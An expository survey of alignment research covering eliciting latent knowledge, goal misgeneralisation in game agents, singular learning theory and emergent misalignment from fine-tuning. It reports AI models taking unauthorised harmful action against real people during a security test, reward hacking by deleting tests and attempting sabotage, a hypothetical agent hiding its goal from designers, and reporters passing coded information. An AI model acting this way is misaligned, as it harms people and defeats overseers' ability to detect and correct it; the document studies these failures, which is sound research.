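"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses a game in which a builder proposes a way of training the reporter and a breaker looks for a conceivable case where it would produce the human simulator. The builder's first proposals extend the labels to harder cases. For example, a person could plan the tampering herself and label the result, since she would know about tricks that an observer would miss. The breaker answers with a reporter that draws the best conclusions any human could, checking for every trick a person might think of. AI assistants could teach people to recognise more tricks, but the predictor might still rely on physics that nobody has learned. People could even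 adopt the predictor's whole model of the world, but might find nothing in it that they recognised as a diamond.

Later proposals leave the labels alone and penalise features that a human simulator should have.

| Penalise a reporter if it | Why this might favour the translator | How the simulator could still win |
|---|---|---|
| Is complicated | The translator only has to define human concepts, without reproducing human reasoning | With a large enough predictor, translating becomes the more complicated task |
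| Needs a lot of computation | The translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already drawn | The training questions may be easy to answer by human reasoning |
| Uses results that the predictor computes late | The predictor works out where the diamond is before it works out the picture | It may be clear that nobody will notice a theft before it is clear whether there will be one |
| Works with many different predictors | A dictionary suits only one language, but the simulator needs only the video | The simulator can check which predictor it has and give nonsense answers for any other |

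In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new ideas. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, including 32 main prizes, according to its *ELK prize results*. One popular idea was to reward the reporter when its answers helped a second AI system with a task, since true answers should be more useful than guesses at what people believe. But a reporter could also pass on information in code, through its choice of words or its answers to questions people cannot check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon.

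Another prizewinner suggested that the reporter's answers should change smoothly. In a hypothetical series of thefts, the screen goes up faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator answers the last two cases almost identically, while the human simulator switches from "No" to "Yes". But the predictor's internal state may not change smoothly either. If it resembles a list of sentences, inserting one "not" barely alters the state but greatly changes the world it describes.

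In the game, a single conceivable failure is enough to reject a method, because Christiano and colleagues want one that would work however capable the system became. Their results show that none of these methods is guaranteed to work, but not how often ordinary training would produce a human simulator. Christiano and colleagues also leave open whether clever training data could make honest translation the strategy that needs the least computation. A follow-up, Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, tries to distinguish two reasons for predicting that the diamond will appear on camera: it is there, or someone will have tampered with the camera.

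### Reading knowledge out of language models

Experiments have been more encouraging, though on an easier problem. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on the models' internal activity to tell right answers from wrong ones. A probe that merely follows the model's output gets worse at this when the model switches from truthful to untruthful answers. The best method recovered 89% of that loss in performance, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe. A detector that looked for unusual internal activity also flagged the untruthful behaviour, scoring 0.95 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

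These models therefore kept a usable record of the right answer while giving the wrong one. But people already knew the right answers and had the concepts to state them, so the experiment doesn't show what a probe would find if the predictor used concepts that people lack.

Other methods do without labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes an early one, by Burns and colleagues, which relies on logical consistency. If p is the probability of being true that a probe assigns to a statement, then

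p(statement) + p(its negation) = 1

The method searches for a pattern of internal activity that obeys this rule. Farquhar and colleagues objected that such methods often find some other prominent feature instead of knowledge. In the vault example, that feature could be "a typical person would believe this", which obeys the rule about as well as "this is true". *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* still finds that newer methods of this kind can match or exceed human supervision on various tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. This is a good reason to use them where human labels are poor, but it doesn't establish which of the two reporters they produce, because on most tasks that researchers can score, the truth is the same as what a careful person would believe.

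*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on judgements from evaluators of varying quality, telling it how good each evaluator is, and then, when using the model, asking for what an ideal evaluator would approve. This depends on the model extrapolating from better evaluators to the truth, but it might instead extrapolate to a very careful human who sees only the video.

### The concepts behind people's choices

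A system that learns values from behaviour has to translate in the other direction too, because people act on their own simplified picture of a situation. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a pedestrian standing in a bike lane. An observer who assumes she knows what a bike lane is might conclude she wants a bicycle to hit her.

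Given a recorded path ζ, standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the person knows T, the true rule for what each action leads to. Rane and colleagues infer the reward function R together with T̃, the rule the person has in mind:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) ∝ P(ζ | R, T̃) × P(R, T̃)

They then compare the policy a system learns this way with the one it learns by assuming T. On the real task, the difference in value between the two policies is at most

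γ × Rmax / (1 − γ)² × D

Here Rmax is the largest reward in absolute value, γ is the discount on later rewards, and D is the largest disagreement between T and T̃ about the results of any action. With γ = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and D = 0.01, the bound is 99, in a task where no policy can earn more than 100 in total. This D corresponds to a person who misplaces half a percent of the probability. The formula only gives an upper limit on the damage, and Rane and colleagues used simulations to check whether damage occurs.

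In a simulated city, Alice prefers a bakery to a fast food restaurant. She could walk through some of the buildings, which are unlocked, but she treats every building as an obstacle. On two of the three maps, the bakery is in a courtyard reachable only through an unlocked building, so she goes to the restaurant. A system that assumed she knew about the unlocked buildings confidently concluded that she preferred the restaurant. A system that also inferred what she knew got her preference right, although she had visited the bakery only once.

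Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked what each walker knew and wanted. In the three easier scenarios, 98% or 99% inferred the right preference. In the hard one, 70% did, so people find this difficult too, though they do well above chance. Across the four scenarios, people's answers correlated at 0.97 with the answers of the system that modelled the walker's knowledge and at 0.76 with the other system's, though four points are few for a correlation.

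The task was also simpler than real life. The instructions told participants that some walkers would not notice the shortcuts, and the system chose between only these two pictures of the city. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features that a person might or might not have in mind. An engineer who cuts off a district may not know of a spare connection, may think it is under repair, or may have decided to protect it, and the log would look the same in all three cases.

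### Natural abstractions

The breaker in the vault game assumes that the predictor's concepts may be very different from ours. Wentworth has since given reasons to expect many of them to be the same. The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that the world makes certain high-level concepts useful, so different learners tend to arrive at them. Even a system with a radically different model would notice that trees form a repeating pattern, because it could learn something about one tree by examining another.

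With David Lorell, Wentworth has proved theorems about when such agreement must occur. Take a coin of unknown bias that someone flips two thousand times. The first thousand flips are enough to estimate the bias closely, and so are the second thousand. Given the bias, neither half helps to predict the other. In general, let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of what a learner can observe. A variable Λ is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

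- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone is enough to work out Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

Suppose a person and an AI system make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different latent variables. The person's variable Λ meets the redundancy condition, and the system's variable M meets the mediation condition. Then Λ is a function of M, so a translation exists. In the exact case the proof is short:

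1. By redundancy, Λ = f(X₁) and also Λ = g(X₂), for some functions f and g.
2. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given M, so f(X₁) and g(X₂) are independent given M as well.
3. But f(X₁) and g(X₂) are the same quantity. A quantity that is independent of itself cannot vary, so M fixes the value of Λ.

If both variables meet both conditions, each determines the other. Wentworth and Lorell also prove approximate versions, in which small violations of the conditions lead to small errors in the translation. They show that without further assumptions, no weaker conditions guarantee a translation.

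The first power company's concept of a sound line comes close to meeting both conditions. If the inspector splits the ten signs into two groups of five, a majority vote in either group identifies the line's condition 99% of the time. The second company's concept fails because whether a line passes seven checks out of ten depends on both groups, and usually can't be determined from either group alone.

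The theorems don't solve the vault problem, for several reasons. A good screen makes the camera's view useless for telling whether the diamond is there, so redundancy fails for exactly the observations that people rely on. The diamond's absence may still leave traces elsewhere, on the pedestal or in the thief's bag, and a predictor that models those may well have the concept. The theorems also assume that the person and the system make the same predictions, but people use the system because it predicts better than they do. Finally, the theorems prove that a translation exists without identifying it, so the overseer still has to tell the right function from the human simulator, which gives the same answers on every case she can check.

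### Whether networks learn the same concepts

If the hypothesis is right, networks with different designs and training should come to represent the world in similar ways. Minyoung Huh and colleagues argued in 2024 that they do, and that more capable networks are more alike. In one test, they gave pictures to a vision network and the pictures' captions to language models. For each of about a thousand picture-caption pairs, they listed the ten other pairs that produced the most similar internal activity in each network, then counted how many appeared on both networks' lists. Better language models had more overlap with the vision network, even though they had not been trained on images.

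The highest scores were around 0.16, meaning the two networks shared fewer than two in ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.01, so the agreement is real, but Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap between these scores and perfect agreement is noise or a deep difference. The score also depends on which items are compared. Among a thousand varied pictures, the nearest neighbours of a horse may be other large animals, and two networks can share those neighbours without representing what makes a horse healthy in the same way. Some other measures of similarity rise as networks get wider even when the networks have nothing in common, because with enough dimensions every item is roughly equally far from every other.

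Networks may also converge on human concepts because their training data comes from people, who chose what to photograph and wrote the captions. This would explain why probes find so much that people recognise. It would reassure an overseer about language models, but less so about a network that learns to control a grid from sensor readings. In 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered it possible that language models think mostly in human concepts, but also that some of their thinking is alien and has no short explanation.

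### Knowing what people value

Matthew Barnett argued in 2023 that language models had already removed one difficulty that earlier writers on alignment expected. Those writers thought it would be very hard to produce an explicit function that judges outcomes as people do. In Barnett's view, GPT-4 came close to being such a function, because anyone could describe an outcome to it and get a judgement roughly as sensible as an ordinary person's. Developers can question an explicit function, look for its mistakes and use it to train other systems.

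Yudkowsky and others replied that the hard part had always been making a system act on human values, rather than getting it to understand them. Barnett had anticipated this reply and said his claim was about what people can now specify, not what a system understands. In the chain from wants to outcomes, his claim concerns σ, the step from the target to the specification, while the reply concerns training, so both can be right.

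Even for σ, the pointers problem limits how much has become easier. A language model learned about values largely from what people write, so its judgment of a described outcome may be close to a prediction of what people would say about that description. The human simulator in the vault makes the same kind of prediction. If the model reads that outages have halved, in a report that leaves out the safety thresholds, it may approve for the same reason the engineers did. It may also do better than the engineers, for instance by asking how the agent achieved such a large reduction. Barnett's argument is strongest where a description can include everything that matters, and weakest where another system is searching for outcomes that sound good when described.

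Researchers have since tested more directly whether a model that has a concept acts on it. During a security test in July 2026, the Anthropic model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The UK AI Security Institute, which had run the test, published an analysis in October. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the episode in simulation, adding more and more evidence that the person affected was real and off limits. At each stage they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the situation.

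With about four additions, the model was more likely than not to answer that the act would do harm and was outside the task. With sixteen additions, it still went ahead in every run. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to do it, the model still went ahead in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models often did what they had said would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models.

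The model's answers changed with the evidence, so it had the concept of harming a real person and could apply it, but its behavior during the task hardly changed. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they could not test this without details of the training. The models' written reasoning is consistent with two different failures. In the runs where they went ahead, the models explicitly considered harm to real people in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model, so in many runs they may never have applied the concept. In other runs, the model considered the harm but dismissed it, often by asserting on poor grounds that the people were simulated. A reminder to consider who might be affected could help with the first failure, but in the second the model had already done so.

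## Why training data leave the goal open

Even if an overseer chooses a sensible target, writes a correct reward function and trains a system that has all the right concepts, the system may pursue something else. This can happen because of underdetermination, which means that several policies or goals fit the same training data equally well. Two policies that take the same action in every training situation earn the same reward, so their scores give no reason to choose one over the other, but they may act completely differently in other situations.

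One example is the grid company's agent, which learned to restart servers at night rather than when load is low. Researchers have produced the same failure in video games, where they can measure how often it occurs and test what the agent learned instead.

### A coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and has to reach a coin while avoiding monsters and lava. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million steps. The agent earned 10 points for reaching the coin and none for anything else, so the reward function was correct. But in every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

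Langosco and colleagues then tested the agent on levels with the coin in a random place. It still dodged obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the right-hand end. This is goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent's abilities carry over to new situations but its goal does not. They consider it potentially more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent with the wrong goal can use its abilities to do damage.

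In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on 50,000 test levels. Their agent collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moved and jumped to the right collected it in 55.50%, because the coin was often in the way. The agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and getting stuck less often. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

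"Move right" and "go to the end wall" both describe this behaviour. To find out which was correct, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and went through it every time, so "move right" was the better description. A second network, the critic, estimates how much reward is still to come, and its estimates guide the agent's training. It gave the highest values to positions just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The same training run had therefore produced a different wrong goal in each network.

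In other games, training left other features of the goal undetermined. One agent learned to find a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Another agent earned points for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it went out of its way to collect them all before opening the last chests, although it needed only half of them.

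These agents score badly on the reward function itself, so they are not reward hacking. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to do so by following an expert. After training, when losing points no longer changed the agent's parameters, the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order. The agent followed the new expert and kept losing points, even though it could observe the losses.

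### Adding examples that separate the goals

One remedy is to add training situations in which the two goals call for different actions. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. In another replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins only in the rightmost fifth of each level learned to find coins anywhere.

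The share of training examples needed to teach the intended goal varies between games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in mazes where the cheese was usually in the top left corner. The mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. When the cheese usually lay on a dish instead, separating the two in 1% of the mazes was enough to teach the mouse to look for the cheese. An engineer with a new task would not know in advance what percentage it needs.

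If only a small share of the training levels separates the intended goal from a wrong one, training can still produce a policy with the wrong goal. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and this share is α. A policy that pursues the wrong goal perfectly then loses at most α on average. Training never reaches the best possible score exactly, so suppose it stops within ε of it. If α is no larger than ε, the policy with the wrong goal scores well enough to be the result of training. This shows only that the failure is possible, not which of the acceptable policies training will find.

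Armstrong and colleagues instead asked a person to choose the goal. Their agent explored 50 levels with the coin in new places, without receiving any reward information, and constructed two reward functions that fitted its training, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. The person chose between two pictures, one for each function. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of test levels. An agent that pursued the average of both functions, without human input, collected it in 65.42%.

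One bit was enough because the algorithm had already reduced the possibilities to two, one of which was right. Doing this is much easier in a game with one coin and one direction of travel than on a power grid. The algorithm is also proprietary, so it is hard for others to judge how well it would extend to other settings.

### From patterns in data to behaviour

When the data do not settle the choice, inductive bias does. Langosco and colleagues expect training to favour proxies that depend on simpler features or that provide reward more often than the intended goal. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues give a more general account, which traces the choice from the data to the system's behaviour. For the grid company's agent it would run like this:

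1. **Structure in the data.** In the simulator, low load always coincides with night.
2. **The loss landscape.** The data determine the loss of every possible setting of the parameters. If we picture loss as height, the settings that implement a good rule form a valley. "Restart at night" and "restart at low load" are two valleys with equally low floors. The first rule only needs a clock, while the second may need readings from many sensors, so the first valley is probably much wider.
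3. **Internal structure.** Training moves the parameters downhill until they settle, more often in the wide valley. The network then contains a mechanism that reads the clock.
4. **Behaviour.** On a cold January night, this mechanism restarts a server at peak load.

Developers mostly work on the first step and test the last. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that an explanation of generalisation must include the two steps in between, because networks with the same training loss can contain different mechanisms.

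Networks also learn some patterns earlier and more firmly than others. Small language models, for example, learn which words tend to follow each other before they learn longer sequences, and learn to match nested brackets later still. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry that some patterns in real data are both easy to learn and dangerous. A system could pick up the pattern that human decisions are comparatively poor, and gradually sideline people without openly contradicting them.

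### Measuring how simple a solution is

The width of a valley can be made precise. Let V(ε) be the volume of nearby parameter settings whose loss is within ε of the valley floor. For small ε, leaving out a minor correction,

V(ε) ≈ c × ε^λ

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models, including neural networks, in which many parameter settings do the same thing. Halving ε divides the volume by 2^λ, so λ is the number of bits it takes to specify a setting that is twice as close to the best loss.

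Suppose a model has one parameter w and its loss is w². The settings with loss below ε lie between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2√ε and λ is 1/2. Adding a second parameter that has no effect on the loss leaves λ at 1/2. If the second parameter also has to be set correctly, so that the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε and λ is 1. In simple cases like these, λ is half the number of parameters that have to be set correctly. A large network may have a much lower λ than its size suggests, because many changes to its parameters have no effect on the loss or cancel each other out.

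A solution with a low λ is therefore simple in the sense that much of the network could be different without affecting performance on the training data. A person would not always call such a solution simple. λ depends on the network's design and the data as well as on the rule.

### When a simpler, less accurate solution wins

Simplicity can outweigh accuracy as well as break ties. The clearest argument for this concerns Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability p(w) for every parameter setting w and updates it on n examples:

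p(w | data) ∝ p(w) × exp(−n L(w))

Here L(w) is the average loss. The total probability of a valley depends on its depth and its width:

1. Settings whose loss is much more than 1/n above the valley floor get little weight, because the exponential factor is small.
2. The volume of the remaining settings is about (1/n)^λ, or n^−λ.
3. Each of them has a weight of about exp(−nL), where L is now the loss at the valley floor. The whole valley therefore has a weight of about exp(−nL) × n^−λ.

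Taking the negative logarithm gives nL + λ log n, and the valley with the lower total is more probable. Now compare a simple solution with an accurate one. Let ΔL be the extra loss of the simple solution and Δλ the extra complexity of the accurate one. The simple solution is more probable when n ΔL < Δλ log n, or

n / log n < Δλ / ΔL

For example, with a complexity gap of 100 and a loss gap of 0.01, the right-hand side is 10,000. With natural logarithms, n / log n reaches 10,000 when n is about 117,000. Up to that point the simple solution is more probable, although it fits the data worse.

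This also gives a way to think about rare training levels. Suppose that the two solutions differ only on a small share of the examples, and that each of those adds 1 to the simple solution's loss. The loss gap then equals the share. With a complexity gap of 100:

| Share of examples that separate the solutions | Examples before the accurate solution wins | Number of those that separate them |
|---|---|---|
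| 10% | 9,100 | 910 |
| 1% | 117,000 | 1,170 |
| 0.1% | 1.4 million | 1,420 |
| None | The simple solution always wins | |

The accurate solution needs about the same number of separating examples however rare they are, so a developer could in principle make up for rarity by training on more data. This may work less well in practice. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained an agent for substantially longer in the game with the dish, it became only slightly more robust.

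Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues draw a more worrying conclusion. If developers wrote a constitution and thousands of pages of further guidance, and exactly one way of behaving fit all of it best, outer alignment would be perfect. But a much simpler shortcut that complies with most of the guidance could still be more probable than that behaviour, however much data the developers could obtain.

This result is about Bayesian inference, and it is only a hypothesis that it carries over to ordinary training. Bayesian inference weighs every parameter setting at once, whereas ordinary training follows one path downhill from a random start, and nobody has proved that such paths usually end where the Bayesian probability is high. The formula also leaves out smaller terms that can matter when n is small. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks first approached a simple,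 general solution to a regression task and then moved to a more complex one that memorised the training tasks. This is the predicted order, but that doesn't show that the cause is the same.

### Working backwards from a solution to the data

A developer might change either the loss gap or the complexity gap in the inequality. Adding examples on which the solutions give different answers raises the loss gap. The complexity gap can change too, because λ depends on the data. Patterning, the method Wang and Murfet used to influence how networks judge strings of brackets, changes the complexity gap, so it can use examples on which both solutions give the same answer.

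In the method's equation, dμ = χ dh, the matrix χ records how much each measurement of the network responds to each kind of example. Retraining a network for every possible change of data would be hopelessly slow. Wang and Murfet instead estimate the responses from a single trained network. They make many copies that differ slightly in one part, and use

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L)

where φ is how much the change raises the copy's overall loss, ℓ is the copy's loss on one particular example, and L is its average loss. Giving that example more weight makes copies that do badly on it less probable. If those copies also tend to have a high φ, the average φ falls, which explains the minus sign. *Structural Inference* (2025) introduced these measurements, which physicists would call susceptibilities, to pick out known mechanisms in a small language model.

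To work backwards from a wanted change to the data that would produce it, Wang and Murfet break χ down into pairs, each linking one pattern in the data to one change in the network with a strength σ. The pseudo-inverse finds the data pattern linked to the wanted change and divides by σ. A change of 1 unit therefore requires a data shift of 0.5 when σ = 2, but a shift of 100 when σ = 0.01, which is far too large for an equation that holds only for small shifts. Changes linked to no data pattern are out of reach, and an engineer would need new kinds of data or a different network to produce them.

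### Growing and suppressing a mechanism

Wang and Murfet first tested the method on a language model with 3 million parameters. Such models develop an induction circuit, a mechanism that continues repeated text. If a rare name has appeared once and its first syllable appears again, the circuit finds the earlier occurrence and copies what came next.

The measurements linked this circuit to one pattern in the data. Wang and Murfet scored the words and word fragments in their training text by how strongly they showed the pattern. They then trained new models, four at each setting, giving the strongest examples zero, one, two or four times their usual weight. With a weight of zero, the circuit barely formed. With weights of two and four, it formed earlier and was stronger. Models with normal weights usually had one copying component, sometimes two, while those with a weight of four often had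 three.

Unsurprisingly, a model learns less about repetition when repetitions don't count. The result is more interesting as a test of the measurements, which identified the relevant text by how the network's parts responded to it. Suppressing the circuit also had side effects, changing how the models responded to numbers and word endings and raising their loss on ordinary text.

### Choosing between two rules for brackets

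The bracket task is a harder test. The counting rule and the nesting rule both fit the training data perfectly, so the loss gap is zero and, according to the theory, only the complexity gap matters.

Wang and Murfet took three networks that had learned to nest and three that mostly counted, and measured how each would respond to 1,024 training strings. Two types of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings have two brackets too many of one kind, and their running count of closing brackets usually exceeds that of opening brackets for more of the string. The nesting and counting rules both reject all of these strings. Wang and Murfet generated thousands more of each type, replaced other incorrect strings with them, and trained 100 new networks on each data set.

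| Training data | Predicted effect on complexity | Measured effect on complexity | Mean accuracy on strings where the rules disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" strings | Nesting becomes more complex | As predicted | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" strings | Counting becomes more complex | Both rules become simpler, nesting much more so | 0.497 |

The first intervention is good evidence for the theory because it raised the local learning coefficient of nesting networks and barely changed that of counting networks. The second worked by an unintended mechanism, but an engineer who checked only the behaviour would have counted it as confirmation. It was also weaker, perhaps because the two types of string differ in rarity. Among 100,000 random strings, about 3,700 are almost equal and only about 500 are almost nested, so extra copies of almost nested strings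 change the data more.

If two rules have equal loss, the Bayesian odds in favour of the simpler one are n^Δλ to 1. The training set had 200,000 strings (n), so a complexity gap (Δλ) of 1 would give odds of 200,000 to 1. Yet the original networks, all trained on the same strings, learned different rules depending on their starting values and the order of the data. Either the two rules were almost equally complex, or the starting point matters in a way that the Bayesian calculation leaves out.

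### Larger models

No published work seems to have tested patterning on a larger model. The nearest work measures structure without changing it. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied the same kind of measurement to Pythia-14M, a language model with 14 million parameters, and found organised responses to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of particular fields. The structure persisted across models of different sizes. This is encouraging because patterning can only target structure that the measurements detect.

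One obstacle is the amount of computation required. The measurements for the induction experiment took about 500 times as much as training the model once. Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall as models grow, because the computation needed for efficient training grows with the square of a model's size, while the computation needed to measure a fixed set of examples grows only in proportion to it. But the induction experiment scored much of the training text itself, and larger models train on more text. For experiments like that, Wang and Murfet suggest training a second model to predict the measurements.

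A developer also has to know what to aim for. To repeat the bracket experiment, the grid company would need one agent that restarts servers at low load and another that restarts them at night. If the company could tell the two agents apart, it would already have found the problem. Wang and Murfet suggest that developers could instead specify constraints, such as "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". Developers would then not have to list every bad solution, but someone would still have to identify the patterns.

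### Whether trial and error is enough

Developers may not need this theory. In CoinRun, randomising 2% of the levels helped the agent more than any calculation of complexity did, and a developer can automate the search for useful levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues automated it with an adversary, a program that searches for levels where the agent has high regret, meaning it scores far below the best possible score. An agent that runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary selects more of those levels and the agent has to learn to find the cheese.

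They prove that if training gets within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret, the agent will also score within ε of the best possible in use, on any mixture of the available levels. In the experiments, adversaries usually helped a great deal. The most advanced one, which could edit levels and knew the best possible score for each, prevented goal misgeneralisation in all three games, even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

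Even in this best case for trial and error, the adversary has to find or construct a separating level. When it had to estimate the best possible score in the game with keys and chests, poor estimates misdirected its search, and the agent did worse than with ordinary training. The reward function also has to be right in the rare levels, which designers are least likely to have thought about. If the grid company's simulator cannot represent a cold night with high demand, no search through its simulations will reveal the agent's mistake.

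A sufficiently capable agent could defeat the search as well. Shah and colleagues imagine two advanced systems. One does what its designers intend, and the other has a different goal but knows that its designers would penalise it for showing that goal. Both behave identically in training, so an adversary finds no regret in either. Telling them apart would require other evidence, such as evidence about their internal structure.

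### Whether the understanding is attainable

Others doubt that anyone can understand large networks well enough, and would rather work on safeguards during use and on policy. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that researchers have already found interpretable structure in large language models using fairly simple techniques. They also quote the astronomer Arthur Eddington, who wrote in 1926 about how impossible it seemed to study the interior of stars. But astronomers could test theories of the interior against what they saw from outside.

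The comparison is encouraging but not conclusive, since the physics of a star may be much simpler than the contents of a network trained on human writing. The bracket task suggests a better reply, because Wang and Murfet needed to know only how the complexity of two solutions would respond to changes in the data. That takes much less understanding than working out how their networks counted brackets. It is unknown whether such coarse measurements would be enough for a large system, where nobody has a list of the possible solutions.

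### Agents that produce their own data

The theory so far treats the training data as fixed, but an agent that learns by acting helps to produce its own data. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend the theory to this case in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* by replacing loss with regret. Each record of an agent's actions comes from the policy it had at the time, so to assess a new policy, they multiply the regret in each record by the ratio of the actions' probability under the new policy to their probability under the old one. The weighted records give an unbiased estimate of the new policy's regret, and a similar trade-off between regret and complexity follows.

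They tested the predictions on a mouse in an open grid. In the main set of runs, the cheese was in the top left corner in 40% of episodes and in a random place in the rest. The mouse went through three stages:

| Stage | What the mouse did | Average estimate of λ in 25 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moved up or left at random | 28 |
| 2 | Headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it was on the way | 126 |
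| 3 | Went straight to the cheese | 329 |

Regret fell sharply at each change of stage while complexity rose, as the theory predicts. A developer who stopped training during the second stage would have ended up with a mouse that sought the corner, even though most training episodes had placed the cheese at random. Elliott and colleagues chose these settings because they most often produced all three stages. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the second stage.

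The proof assumes that no run can earn more than the best possible average from its starting point. This is true when every action has a fixed result, but not when results are partly random. On the grid company's old servers, where one restart in ten ended in a crash, a clean restart scored +2 while the best average was +1, so the theorem does not cover even this small example. How the result relates to ordinary training is as uncertain here as it is for fixed data. Elliott and colleagues suggest that patterning could also work on agents, by varying the reward function or the situations where episodes start, but they have not tested this.

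## How language models generalise from fine-tuning

Researchers can list the rules that fit the training data in the bracket and maze tasks, but not for a large language model. So they take a finished model, fine-tune it (train it a little further) on a narrow set of examples, and look for changes in everything else it does. Since 2025 they have found several changes that few people would have predicted.

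### Insecure code

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on answers to programming requests. Every answer contained a security hole that the user had not asked for and the assistant did not mention. The resulting model also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). Betley's team named this effect emergent misalignment.

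Two control datasets narrowed down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other contained equally insecure code, but users openly asked for it and gave a legitimate reason, such as teaching a security class. Models trained on either dataset still gave acceptable answers to ordinary questions, so insecure code alone does not produce the effect.

The size of the effect varies a great deal between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on each of thirteen datasets. They then used 3,202 test questions to look for eight kinds of misconduct, such as deception and discrimination, leaving out questions from the same field as the training data. For each kind they computed

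Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

where r and r′ are the rates of misconduct before and after fine-tuning. A model that goes from 50% to 75% has moved halfway to the worst possible rate, so its Δ is 0.5. The average was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to size. Control models, trained on the same prompts with good answers, stayed near zero.

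The two extreme figures may be misleading. Ministral also lost nearly 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so part of its apparent misconduct may be incompetence. Qwen3.8-27B barely changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method did not modify the parts that carry information between words in 48 of its 64 layers.

Seemingly trivial details of the training data also affect how a model generalises. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the examples. Earlier work had reported that a little further training quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for response length.

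The spread is wide, but it follows a pattern. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, took 822 questions that people had put to chatbots and recorded the internal activity each one produced in a model before fine-tuning. They measured how far this activity was from the average for the training prompts:

distance = 1 − cos(activity for the question, average activity for the training prompts)

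The cosine is 1 when two patterns of activity point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated. After fine-tuning, the model tended to give worse answers to questions that were closer to the training data. Across twelve combinations of model and dataset, the rank correlation between closeness and answer quality averaged −0.73 after fine-tuning and −0.07 before, where −1 is a perfect inverse correlation. The method somewhat overstates the correlation because it averages over groups of up to 20 questions and uses the best-fitting layer. Many other layers show the same trend.

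This is a partial forward model, because an engineer can measure the distances before training. But the distances are the network's own and can differ from what a person would expect. Li, Dai and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice. The content stayed the same, but the rate of misaligned answers fell by about half on average.

### The same act in a different context

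Betley's team suggested that when users in the training examples openly ask for insecure code, training on it does not make a model misbehave more widely, because the request explains the code without malice. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that the framing of training prompts had a similar effect on reward hacking in the company's production training. A model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also began to misbehave elsewhere, for example by attempting sabotage. It did so far less when the training prompts said that cheating was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting.

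Both versions of the training reward the same act with the same reward function, and only the instructions differ. If the grid company's simulator rewards deleting failing tests, the engineers could tell the agent during training that deleting tests is allowed there. The agent would still learn to delete tests, but might be less likely to later disable alarms.

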